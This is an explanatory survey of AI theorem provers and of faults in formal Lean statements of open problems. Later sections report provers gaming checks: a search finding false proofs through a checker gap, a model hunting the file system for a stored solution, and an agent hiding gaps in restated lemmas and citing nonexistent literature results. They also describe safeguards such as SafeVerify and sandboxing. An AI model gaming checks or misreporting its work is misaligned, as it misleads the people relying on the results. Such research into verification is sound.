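Lean checked every proof, so AlphaProof was equally sound in every subject, but its coverage varied widely. Between the smallest and largest budgets, its score rose by 37 points in number theory but only nine in combinatorics. This may be because the translator was much worse at combinatorics, which would have left AlphaProof with fewer realistic combinatorics problems to practise on. The tactics and theorems in Lean's library may also suit algebra better.

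It's harder to tell how much of the gain came from test-time learning itself. On the IMO problems, it added nearly 15 points to plain search's best result but used up to 1,000 times as much computing power. Plain search had gained 10.5 points when its computing power grew 360-fold. If that trend had continued, plain search would have reached about 56% at 500 TPU-days, not far below the 58.3% that AlphaProof reached with test-time learning. On the Putnam problems, the same calculation gives about 53% for plain search, compared with 56.1% for test-time learning.

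Search may well have levelled off long before then, particularly if the network never suggested the right tactics. But the results show only that test-time learning can make use of a very large budget, not that it does much better than plain search would, because there is no comparison at the same budget.

These were also competition problems, which Chen and Jiang describe as a closed world where Mathlib already defines the concepts a proof needs. Research can require new definitions, which AlphaProof wasn't trained to invent. The past IMO problems may also be a slightly easier test than new ones, because the researchers kept Lean proofs of them out of the training text but could not rule out solutions in ordinary language. This doesn't apply to the 2024 problems, which came out after training had ended.

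### Reading the proofs

The shortest proof in the supplement is for an IMO problem from 2020. The positive numbers a, b, c and d are in descending order (some may be equal) and add up to 1. The task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1

AlphaProof's proof has only two tactics, shortened here:

```
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted ...
nlinarith [this ..., pow_three (a-b), ...]
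```

The first tactic cites a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. AlphaProof uses a, b, c and d both as the weights and as the numbers to average, which gives

a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

A reader who looks up the theorem can follow this step and learn a useful trick. It remains to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1.

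AlphaProof leaves this to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. The proof supplies a few hints, such as `pow_three (a-b)`, which states that (a − b)³ = (a − b)·(a − b)·(a − b). This is true of any two numbers, so it can't be why the inequality holds. It probably helps because it contains the square (a − b)·(a − b), and `nlinarith` adds the fact that each square it finds is never negative. The kernel checks the resulting combination, but the combination doesn't appear in the proof that people read.

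A person could prove the same step by replacing 1 with (a + b + c + d)³ and expanding it. All the terms are positive, and they include

a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d) + b²(3a + b + 3c + 3d) + c²(3a + 3b + c + 3d) + d²(3a + 3b + 3c + d)

Because the numbers are in descending order, each bracket is at least a + 2b + 3c + 4d. The sum is therefore at least as large as the product, and the leftover terms make (a + b + c + d)³ strictly larger. This argument shows where the proof needs the order of the numbers, which is not clear from the hints to `nlinarith`.

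In another sample proof, the main idea is easier to find than the details. The Putnam problem gives a function f with f(x) + f(1 − 1/x) = arctan x and asks for its integral from 0 to 1. Applying the substitution x → 1 − 1/x three times returns x, which gives three equations that can be solved for f(x). AlphaProof's second tactic states the resulting formula, which is the decisive step. But the proof later considers separately the case in which there are no real numbers. This step is unnecessary, but Lean accepts it because it is logically valid.

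Lemmata found a similar contrast in the IMO 2024 proofs. The number theory proof uses remainders on division by ab + 1, as one of the official solutions does, although the Lean code is ugly and the steps come in an unusual order. Even with Google DeepMind's explanatory comments, the proof of the hardest problem is a very long list of cases that seems to establish nothing general about the functions in question. A reader can check why each case is impossible without learning a general reason why the theorem is true.

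Software can remove some of the clutter. NanoProof deletes tactics one at a time and checks whether the rest still prove the theorem. It shortened 59% of its proofs that had more than one tactic, and in one example it cut a proof from 30 tactics to three. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simplify proofs, because machine-found proofs can run to thousands of lines and are hard for people to understand. A shorter proof is easier to read, but its main step can still be a call to `nlinarith`.

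### What the search tree records

AlphaProof's search tree records the estimated number of proof steps left, along with the usual states, tactics and visit counts. These estimates are easier to check than KataGo's estimates of its winning chances. If the network predicts 20 steps for a goal and the search then proves it in four, the tree shows that the estimate was too high.

Like other search records, the tree doesn't record why the network made its choices, and it omits tactics the network never sampled. A search that runs out of time therefore doesn't show that the statement is unprovable. AlphaProof can also look for a disproof, which would settle the question, but many searches find neither a proof nor a disproof.

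Test-time learning makes a proof's origins harder to trace. By the time AlphaProof proves the target, the network may give a useful tactic a high prior because the tactic came up in a variant two days earlier. The final tree would show the high prior but not where it came from. Someone with a record of all the solved variants could look for the first proof that used the tactic, which might be quite informative, but they would have to search the proofs of hundreds of thousands of statements.

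### NanoProof

Outsiders can't easily produce such trees. Google DeepMind published pseudocode, settings and sample proofs for AlphaProof, but not its training data or runnable code. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof so that other researchers could train and study this kind of prover, and released the data, code and network.

NanoProof's network has 1 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four graphics processors. It solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, in up to 16 attempts each. The earlier HyperTree Proof Search solved 41.0%, and AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem, although the versions of the test and the search budgets differed. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof, including its test-time learning, used about 63,000 times as much computation as NanoProof. NanoProof can't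 yet handle IMO problems.

An open copy could show which parts of the design matter, but the researchers had the resources to test only one. At 32% of nodes, the six sampled tactics included duplicates, so the researchers limited how many of the six could start with the same token. This raised the score on miniF2F's validation problems by 2.0 points with 16 rounds of search. The program rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to an earlier goal, but the researchers didn't measure how this affected the score. They also didn't test the search without AND nodes, progressive sampling or the value estimate.

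It's also unclear whether provers still need this kind of search. Seed-Prover, which uses a large language model to write proofs and relies heavily on Lean's feedback, solved 99.6% of the miniF2F test problems. Kripner and Straka argue that a tree search can reuse a proved subgoal in several branches and divide its effort between subgoals, but they accept that nobody has shown whether a small network with such a search can compete with a large language model at the same cost. The two approaches can also be combined, and AlphaProof has since become a tool for a larger agent.

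NanoProof's search also exploited a gap in its checker. NanoProof communicated with Lean through a program called the Lean REPL, which originally did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel. The search found 12 false proofs of miniF2F validation problems, all of which the REPL accepted. Kripner and Straka print one of them, which Lean rejects when it checks the complete proof in the normal way. Unlike the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained to attack KataGo, NanoProof was not trained to attack its checker. It found the false proofs by trying many tactics and keeping those that passed.

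The researchers now have the kernel check each tactic's contribution as the search runs, and they check every finished proof again without the REPL. AlphaProof also needs a final check, because its search uses temporary axioms to set subgoals aside and to turn a statement into its negation. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the system writes each finished proof to an ordinary file, runs standard Lean on it and confirms that it depends only on Lean's three usual axioms.

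## AlphaProof Nexus and h1: a language model in a loop with the Lean compiler

AlphaProof needed a tree search partly because its network was small and wrote one tactic at a time. General language models can now write and repair whole Lean files. According to Aarhus University, where one of AlphaProof Nexus's developers works, the strongest systems for research mathematics are now typically harnesses around such models. Several research groups have tested how much an explicit search still adds.

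### Aristotle: tree search with informal lemmas

*Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic, describes a prover that produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six IMO 2025 problems, a gold-medal score. The prover has a separate solver for geometry, modelled on AlphaGeometry. For other problems, it combines a tree search with a planning stage in ordinary language.

Aristotle's search resembles AlphaProof's. One model suggests steps and scores states, a variant of PUCT chooses a step, and the search then works on the hardest subgoal that the step leaves. It also adds the negation of each goal as an option, so it can prove that a goal is false and abandon it. Aristotle sets a step's prior by counting samples. If three of ten samples have the same effect in Lean, that step gets a prior of 0.3, even if the model wrote it in three different ways.

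Before each step, the model writes out some reasoning. Its input for later steps leaves out this reasoning but includes the comments it wrote in the Lean code. Harmonic had to force the model to write comments early in training, but later the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep it writing them, which suggests that the comments help the search.

The planning stage works as follows:

1. The model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
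2. It reorganises the proof into a series of lemmas, each with a short proof of its own.
3. It translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages.
4. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas, then uses the proved ones to attack the theorem.

If the theorem is still unproved, the harness marks which lemmas the search proved and prompts the model to revise the list. Many lemmas are useless or mistranslated, but they only waste effort, as AlphaProof's irrelevant variants do.

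### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. The system works on *proof sketches*, Lean files that compile but may contain `sorry` where an argument is missing. The researchers built four versions of it, which they call agents.

| Agent | Gemini in a loop with Lean | Can call AlphaProof | Evolving population of sketches |
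| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agent A is a plain loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the file and replaces a passage, Lean compiles the result, and the harness returns any errors to the model. At the end of a session, a tool called SafeVerify checks whether the model has changed the theorem or added an axiom. If it has, the harness restores the previous version. If gaps remain in the proof, the model writes lessons from the session into the file as a comment, and a new session starts from that file. Several copies of the loop run in parallel without sharing anything, and all of them stop when one completes a proof.

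Agent D, the full system, replaces these separate copies with a shared population of sketches. The program picks one sketch to develop and two others for inspiration. Gemini can then make up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof, which usually gets 400 rounds of search to prove or disprove a gap. The new sketch joins the population if it compiles and leaves the theorem unchanged.

An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so a smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time, and the program converts the rankings into Elo ratings. The ranking prompt allows gaps in routine steps but not gaps that hide the main idea. The program chooses the next sketch from the 64 with the highest ratings, adding a bonus for those it has rarely picked, much as PUCT does for tactics.

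The researchers ran agent D on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also settled 44 of 492 open conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems, and the plain loop proved all nine. They give detailed costs for six. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the plain loop on numbers 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other four. Giving the plain loop access to AlphaProof made little difference on most of the six. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the plain loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the problems.

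The system needed the strong general model but could work without the population or AlphaProof. This surprised the researchers, because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute the result to better language models and the compiler's feedback, and expect that the full system's remaining advantage may shrink.

The comparison covers only problems the full system had already solved, so it couldn't reveal any that only the plain loop would solve. The costs also exclude most of the expense of running the full system on all 353 problems to find these nine.

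### How h1 works

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods which make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, a paper from Meta published in October, apply this argument to provers. They argue that rules for when to plan, split a theorem or compare alternatives are human knowledge of this kind, and that a model in a simple loop may do as well without them. Their harness, h1, repeats five steps:

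1. **Edit.** The model changes a passage in a Lean file. It can also search Mathlib, look up definitions or test a fragment of code separately.
2. **Compile.** Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and unproved goals. The model can go on editing until it reaches a limit, such as 50 turns.
3. **Submit.** The model submits the file when it considers the proof complete, or has to submit it at the turn limit. SafeVerify compares it with the original statement and replays the proof through Lean's kernel.
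4. **Reflect.** If SafeVerify rejects the file, a separate call to a language model condenses the transcript into a summary of what Lean has confirmed, what failed and which lemmas were useful.
5. **Continue.** The model starts again with the original statement, its current file, the feedback and the summary.

The loop ends when SafeVerify accepts a proof or the money runs out. The model may write a plan or divide the theorem into lemmas, but the harness does not require either.

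### Comparisons with the same model

Earlier comparisons often gave the more elaborate system a better model or a larger budget. Moalla and colleagues tried to hold the model fixed and compare costs. PutnamBench contains 672 undergraduate competition problems, and FormalQualBench contains 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. The MerLean harness breaks a theorem down recursively.

| Test and model | System | Result | Average cost |
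| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | h1, one attempt | 598 solved | $1.08 |
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect, four attempts | 597 solved | $1.47 |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nexus plain loop, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full Nexus | 76% | $317 |
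| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | h1 | 9 solved | $43.92 |
| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean | 10 solved | $118.35 |

The PutnamBench costs are averages over all problems, while the others count only successes.

Goedel-Architect builds a graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. In this comparison, it also started from informal proofs. The difference of one problem is negligible, and the cost of h1 is an estimate because the researchers ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines. But Goedel-Architect's developers had tested it against a much weaker simple baseline, which can make an elaborate search look necessary. With the same model and 32 attempts per problem, that baseline solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset, while h1 solved 89% of the full set in one attempt.

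The Erdős comparison covers only problems that all three systems solved at least once, so it leaves out number 125. Full Nexus solved that problem, but all sixteen of h1's attempts ended in timeouts because Lean took too long to check the file. Counting it as a failure lowers h1's average from 82.5% over five problems to about 69% over six. Moalla and colleagues think repeated timeouts should be addressed with a better interface to Lean, not a different loop. They may be right, but the full Nexus search may have helped by finding a proof that was easier for Lean to check.

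With the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open, and it exposed several faulty statements. One of the eight concerns a sequence that begins 4, 16, 63, 249, 984. To get the next term, square the last term and divide by the one before it, then take the nearest whole number strictly below or strictly above the result, alternating between the two. The conjecture was that a much simpler rule gives the same terms from the fifth onward:

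a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4)

For example, 984 = 4·249 − 16 + 4. h1 proved the rule for all terms, whereas a program that checks them one by one can cover only finitely many.

### The interface still matters

Simple loops can also perform badly. One of them, AxProverBase, makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69. About 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import. This can't happen in h1, which loads all of Mathlib in advance.

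The researchers also varied h1 itself on these 100 problems and on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at PhD-exam level or beyond.

| Version of h1 | PutnamBench subset | FATE-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Lean tools | 69 | 63 |
| Editing and compiling only | 49 | 49 |
| Summary after every turn | 50 | 39 |
| Summary after up to 10 turns | 72 | 65 |
| Summary after up to 200 turns | 60 | 52 |

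Any single search tool, or the ability to test code fragments, recovered most of the gain from the full set of tools. The model apparently needs some way to look things up or try them out, but which one matters less. Frequent summaries discard context the model could still use, while very long contexts seem to make it less effective.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 63 FATE-X problems with Claude Opus 4.8. Replacing its standard tools and prompt with h1's raised this to 73, and h1 itself solved 83. Claude Code can stop before its proof has been checked or after it has been rejected, whereas h1 starts another round. The summaries also raised h1's PutnamBench score from 554 to 598 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

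These results qualify the bitter lesson because human design still makes a large difference, though here it goes into tools, prompts and error handling instead of a search strategy. Moalla and colleagues accept this and suggest that models may eventually build their own harnesses.

Their case is also weaker for very long proofs, because h1 works in a single file. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that organises a proof around a blueprint of lemmas. The harness formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers. It used 14,592 lines of Lean for one pair of Erdős problems, while the longest proof h1 found had 7,124 lines. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours, but it has an imposed search of its own, so its failure doesn't show that a simple loop would fail.

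### OEIS Open: a simple agent on 492 conjectures

In *OEIS Open*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 OEIS conjectures to a simple agent. The agent had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much remained of its $50 budget for each conjecture.

| System | Conjectures settled | Average cost per settled conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
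| Simple agent, Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% (147) | $10 |
| Simple agent, GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Simple agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% (44) | about $10 |

The simple agent with Claude settled more than three times as many statements as Nexus at a similar cost. But Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after the Gemini model in Nexus, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the simpler design. People reviewed all 44 statements that Nexus settled and found them faithful to the original conjectures, whereas Adamczewski did no such review and expects some of the 492 statements to be faulty.

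Comparing different agents that use the same models is a better test of the design. Adamczewski tried two additions on a random 100 of the conjectures: a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and a more complex agent with subagents, lasting memory and a to-do list. Neither raised the score. This is evidence against those two additions, but the study didn't test an evolving population like the one in Nexus.

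Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, and with $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of the 100. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, so their being open is weak evidence that they were hard.

### From visit counts to summaries

Proof checking has remained strict despite the move to simple loops. Nexus, h1 and Adamczewski's agent all rely on SafeVerify. Adamczewski's agent could tamper with its own copy of Lean, so only the text of its proof leaves that environment. A second isolated environment compiles the proof, and a third checks it. Moalla and colleagues saw a model search the file system for a stored solution using a tool meant for testing code fragments, which is one reason for such precautions.

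It has become harder to tell why a system tried one approach over another. In AlphaProof, a reader can trace each choice to the numbers in the tree. Full Nexus still records visit counts, but for whole sketches, and the ratings that guide it come from a language model's rankings. h1 has no such numbers. Its model decides while reasoning whether to repair a lemma or abandon the whole approach, so a reader can only examine the text.

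One of h1's successful attempts took 1,123 rounds, which could contain over 56,000 turns at 50 turns per round. Another ran for 95 hours. With so much text, a person would naturally read only the summaries. These are also all that the model retains of its earlier reasoning, apart from anything it left in the Lean file.

But each summary is based partly on the previous one. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. The model may therefore lose its reason for rejecting an approach, although any lemma it has proved remains in the file.

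The model that writes the summaries is instructed never to repeat a claim that the problem is open, impossible or too hard, "not even when the prover concluded it". The researchers added this rule because the prover tended to accept such claims and stop looking for a proof. The rule makes sense for finding proofs, but someone who read only the summaries might not learn that the prover had repeatedly concluded that the problem was impossible or too hard.

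The researchers had seen a summary present the prover's unverified claim as fact, so another instruction requires the summary to attribute such claims to the prover and to state as fact only what is in the file and what the verifier returned. No program checks whether the summary follows these rules.

A mathematician may nevertheless learn more from a transcript than from a tree of tactics. The tree might show that a search spent 5,000 visits on one subgoal and never proved it. A transcript could show that the model tried induction, got stuck on an inequality and looked for a stronger bound. As with other written reasoning, this explanation may not be what caused the model's choice, but a mathematician can still use it for proof ideas.

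Proof sketches are useful for a similar reason. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that mathematicians who worked with Nexus found that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. They could go straight to the gaps, because Lean had already checked how the rest of the argument fitted together. This evidence comes from the system's developers and their collaborators, not from a controlled test, but the advantage is plausible because an unfinished sketch shows the plan of a proof, and readers don't have to trust the model about the parts that Lean has checked.

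A finished proof may still need work before people can read it. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, starting from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the mathematician Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. The paper explains the simplified version in ordinary mathematical language.

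## Formal Conjectures: when the checked statement is not the intended one

AlphaProof Nexus and h1 both took open problems from Formal Conjectures, a public library of mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Each open problem is a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem matches what the person who posed the problem meant.

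*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the library, counts 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 have a known proof in ordinary language, and the rest are simpler supporting statements. Newly announced results can also be checked against the library's existing statements. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the Lean version used the library's statement, with changes only to notation and similar housekeeping. The statement was written before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to fit. An existing statement can still fail to express the intended problem, and contributors have so far fixed 291 such misformalizations in the library.

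### How a small slip changes a theorem

A textbook may say that x/x = 1 and leave the reader to assume that x isn't zero. In Lean, division has to return a value for every input, and the convention is that any number divided by zero gives zero. The condition therefore has to be in the statement:

```
theorem with_condition (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x / x = 1
theorem without_condition (x : ℝ) : x / x = 1
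```

The top statement is true, but the bottom one is false because Lean defines 0/0 as 0. A prover could refute it in a line or two without showing anything about division.

The same convention can turn a false claim into a provable one. No real number satisfies 1/x = −x, since multiplying both sides by x gives 1 = −x², and −x² is never positive. Lean nevertheless accepts this:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = -x := ⟨0, by simp⟩
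```

The proof uses x = 0, which makes both sides equal 0. The kernel correctly accepts it because the statement is true under Lean's definition of division. The trick is obvious in a one-line equation, but if the equation filled half a page and the question had been open for thirty years, a report that Lean had accepted a solution would sound like a breakthrough.

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Division can also give an unintended result. In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) give the example of someone who writes 3/2 without specifying the kind of number. Lean treats this as division of natural numbers and discards the remainder, so a person who meant to state that 3/2 = 1.5 can end up with a proof that 3/2 = 1.

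### The faults in the library

*Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 corrected faults by their origin.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean parses the expression differently from what the writer expected | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| The writer overlooks how Lean represents a type or operation | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" covers the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
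| The Lean version misstates the source | 140 | A condition in the source is missing |
| The source relies on an unwritten convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" dropped out of a bound |
| The source itself is mathematically wrong | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

In the polynomial example, the definition required every coefficient to be odd, including those of powers the polynomial doesn't contain. Those coefficients are zero, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would be true simply because there are none.

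About 87% of the faults arose in translation, and the others were already in the source or depended on something the source did not state. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, the Erdős problems website's wording of problem 728, for which Aristotle produced a proof in January 2026, was vague at the time, and Erdős's intention was unclear. The question was trivial if read literally, because it lacked an upper bound on one of its quantities. Formalization can also improve a source. Repeated attempts to write problem 978 in Lean showed that it needed several further conditions, which the website's version now includes.

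### Statements that provers broke

h1 exposed faults by proving or disproving what the library actually said. One was in a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces. The conjecture says, roughly, that any such space with the same overall shape as a sphere, in a loose sense that topologists call homotopy equivalence, really is a sphere. Topologists take for granted that any two points in the space have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which is the *Hausdorff condition*. The Lean definition omitted it and so admitted strange spaces, similar to a line with two zeros that no neighbourhoods can separate. Some of these have the loose shape of a sphere without being one. h1 found a short disproof of the written statement, which left the real conjecture untouched.

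Moalla and colleagues list other faults in an appendix:

- A problem about the smallest triangle among a set of points used signed area, which can be negative, and allowed corners to coincide.
- Another problem required a single number as the answer for every N, although the quantity depends on N.
- A pair of problems in Ramsey theory counted the edges of a graph where the source asks for the number of vertices.
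- Three conjectures from a list in graph theory used the wrong properties of a graph.

The researchers repaired two of the graph conjectures before h1 proved them, so only six of its eight solved problems were in the form the library had distributed.

Problems that ask for a value can fail in another way. A solver allowed to give any expression as the answer can simply restate the question, which makes the theorem true by definition. Moalla and colleagues don't count such results. The library now declares each answer separately and fixes what kind of number it must be. Without a fixed type, the answer to "½ × 2 = ?" could be 1 as a fraction or 0 as a whole number. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark built mostly from the library, avoids an open-ended answer in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share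 a colour. If the question has a definite answer, it is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has three separate conjectures to prove or disprove.

Two Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus worked on, 125 and 741(i), were ambiguous about what the "density" of a set of whole numbers meant. The Lean versions used natural density, the limit of the set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows, which doesn't always exist. After the agent had found proofs for that reading, the problems' wording changed to lower density in one case and upper density in the other, both of which always exist. The agent then solved the corrected versions too.

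Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list, which asks whether two classes of functions are the same, was less straightforward. The agent settled it for functions with real values. Tsoukalas and colleagues found out that Green had meant complex values only because they asked him. The agent couldn't immediately settle that version, but the researchers then ran a numerical search that suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

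### The dispute over Erdős 124

Boris Alexeev used Aristotle and a statement from the library to prove Erdős problem 124, and two papers disagree about what the proof achieved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) says that Aristotle proved a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the misformalization until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* says that the statement included an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it.

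An extra hypothesis weakens a theorem by limiting it to fewer cases. If the proof doesn't use the hypothesis, it still works without it, so this fault would do no harm. But that answers the criticism only if the hypothesis was the statement's only weakness. The rest of the statement could still have been easier than the question Erdős had in mind, in which case both papers would be right, but about different statements. Running Lean again can't resolve the disagreement, so someone has to compare the formal statement with what Erdős wrote and decide which of his formulations counts as the problem.

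### How often translations go wrong

The 291 corrections include only the faults that somebody found, so they don't give an error rate. An audit of 100 statements gives a better estimate. The library's developers had drawn these at random from everything except the open problems, and at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources, even though people review every contribution to the library. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample also contained many simple test statements, which are easier to get right, so the rate among research problems could well be higher.

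Translation by language models is less reliable. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its Lean statements compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful to the source, about the same share as AlphaProof's older translator achieved on olympiad problems. The system had checked each statement against the source text before returning it, so its own review missed many unfaithful statements. Theoretical computer science is hard to formalize because it has intricate conditions on which quantities may depend on which others, so the result may not carry over to other fields.

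### Why search finds the faults

Suppose a library contains 1,000 open problems, and 5% of the statements have a fault that makes them easy. A prover settles 90% of those 50 statements but only 2% of the other 950. That gives 64 solutions, of which 45, or about 70%, are to problems that nobody meant to pose. Reducing the number of faulty statements lowers this share, but they will still be over-represented among the solved ones as long as they are easier than the rest.

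Lean accepts a proof that exploits a condition missing from the formal statement just as it accepts a solution to a famous problem, and a prover will usually find the missing condition sooner. Anyone announcing a result therefore risks claiming to have solved a problem that was only misstated, so the library requires a manual inspection of any result on an open problem.

For library maintainers, though, this doubles as a way to test the formal statements. A short disproof usually shows where the error is, as the odd spaces did for the Poincaré statement. The developers run AlphaProof on new submissions and regularly across the whole library, looking for both proofs and disproofs. It mostly finds misformalizations.

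The test can only find faults that make a statement easy to settle, and it misses some of those. AlphaProof, run ten times at each of two search budgets, disproved none of the 100 audited statements, including the four that are unprovable as written. Those four are probably false, in which case it missed them all. A statement that is slightly weaker than the intended one but still hard is more worrying, because its proof would be long and interesting and would show no sign of a mistake.

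### Tests, comparisons and reviewers

A *test lemma* states something that must be true if a definition is right. A lemma saying that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have failed under the faulty polynomial definition. The library contains 2,144 such tests, and over 98% of them have proofs. When Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate the 492 OEIS conjectures, they required the agent, before trying each conjecture, to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. Such tests are good at finding wrong definitions, but they can't detect a condition missing from the conjecture itself.

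Another approach is to formalize the same claim twice and try to prove each version from the other. If both proofs succeed, the versions are equivalent. Chen and colleagues point out that a proof attempt may fail because the search was too weak. They also describe a method that replaces the second version with a set of auxiliary statements, called shadows, which together characterize the claim. The candidate formalization has to imply every shadow, and the shadows together have to imply the candidate.

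Both methods need a trustworthy reference for comparison. Two translators who share a misreading will produce equivalent statements that are both wrong, and this is quite likely if they are copies of the same model. When no reference exists, some researchers ask two language models to judge the translation and accept it only if they agree, but these models can also share a misreading.

The remaining check is for people to read the statements. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, one of its developers reviewed all 18 statements that an automatic pipeline had produced. The library requires reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and they increasingly use language models to cross-check the text. The 14 faults found in the audit show that such reviewers also miss errors.

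### From "it compiles" to "it is proved"

Even with the right statement, a file that compiles may not contain a proof, most simply because a placeholder still stands in for a missing step. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best unfinished sketches from problems their agent had failed to solve. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, so a sketch with a single gap could be no closer to a proof than at the start. It kept doing this even when prompted not to. In other sketches it labelled unproved lemmas as known results from the literature, but the researchers found that no such results existed.

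A proof can also rest on a new axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. *Formal Conjectures* allows only Lean's three standard axioms. This rule excludes placeholders too, because Lean records each one as an axiom.

The rule also excludes steps that rely on compiled code. Lean can run a long calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accept the output without the kernel repeating it. The result is probably right, but it depends on the compiler, a far larger program than the kernel. When Moalla and colleagues rechecked proofs that the simple prover AxProverBase had counted as successes, they removed 35 across nine sets of runs because the proofs relied on compiled code.

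A submission can also fail by changing the question. It might alter the theorem, a definition the theorem depends on, or the surrounding environment, so that familiar symbols mean something different. The text of the theorem can look the same afterwards.

SafeVerify and Comparator, which Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, are designed to catch these failures. For h1, the harness compiles the original statement in advance and stores it where the prover can't reach it. It accepts only the submission's source text, which it compiles in a fresh environment without network access. SafeVerify then compares the submitted theorem with the stored original, rejects any axiom that isn't permitted, and replays every new declaration through the kernel.

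Comparator makes the same checks as SafeVerify and also runs the compilation in its own sandbox, which SafeVerify leaves to the harness. Moalla and colleagues chose SafeVerify partly because it also accepts a proof that the statement is false.

These checks matter in ordinary use, even without malice. Moalla and colleagues looked at 30 problems that h1 had solved but on which Claude Code had stopped normally without an accepted proof. SafeVerify had rejected Claude Code's final file in 28 of them.

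Both tools depend on the kernel, and SafeVerify also trusts the libraries that a problem imports. Besides the two kernel bugs of July 2026, *Formal Conjectures* points to a discussion of one more exploit, which has since been fixed. But even a flawless kernel wouldn't catch an error in the stored original, because the tools compare the submission with that file and not with what the mathematician meant.

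### What a person still has to read

A person can know what a theorem says without reading its proof, but has to read the statement, the definitions it uses directly or indirectly, and any added axioms. A tool by Yanahama and Sannai lists these automatically. It starts from the theorem and follows every dependency except those that occur only inside a theorem's proof, which the kernel has checked. It includes everything a definition depends on, because a change there can alter what the theorem means.

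The table shows the effect on five theorems from large Lean projects. An item is a definition or theorem that belongs to the project rather than to Mathlib.

| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| Prime number theorem, weak form | 213 | 2 |
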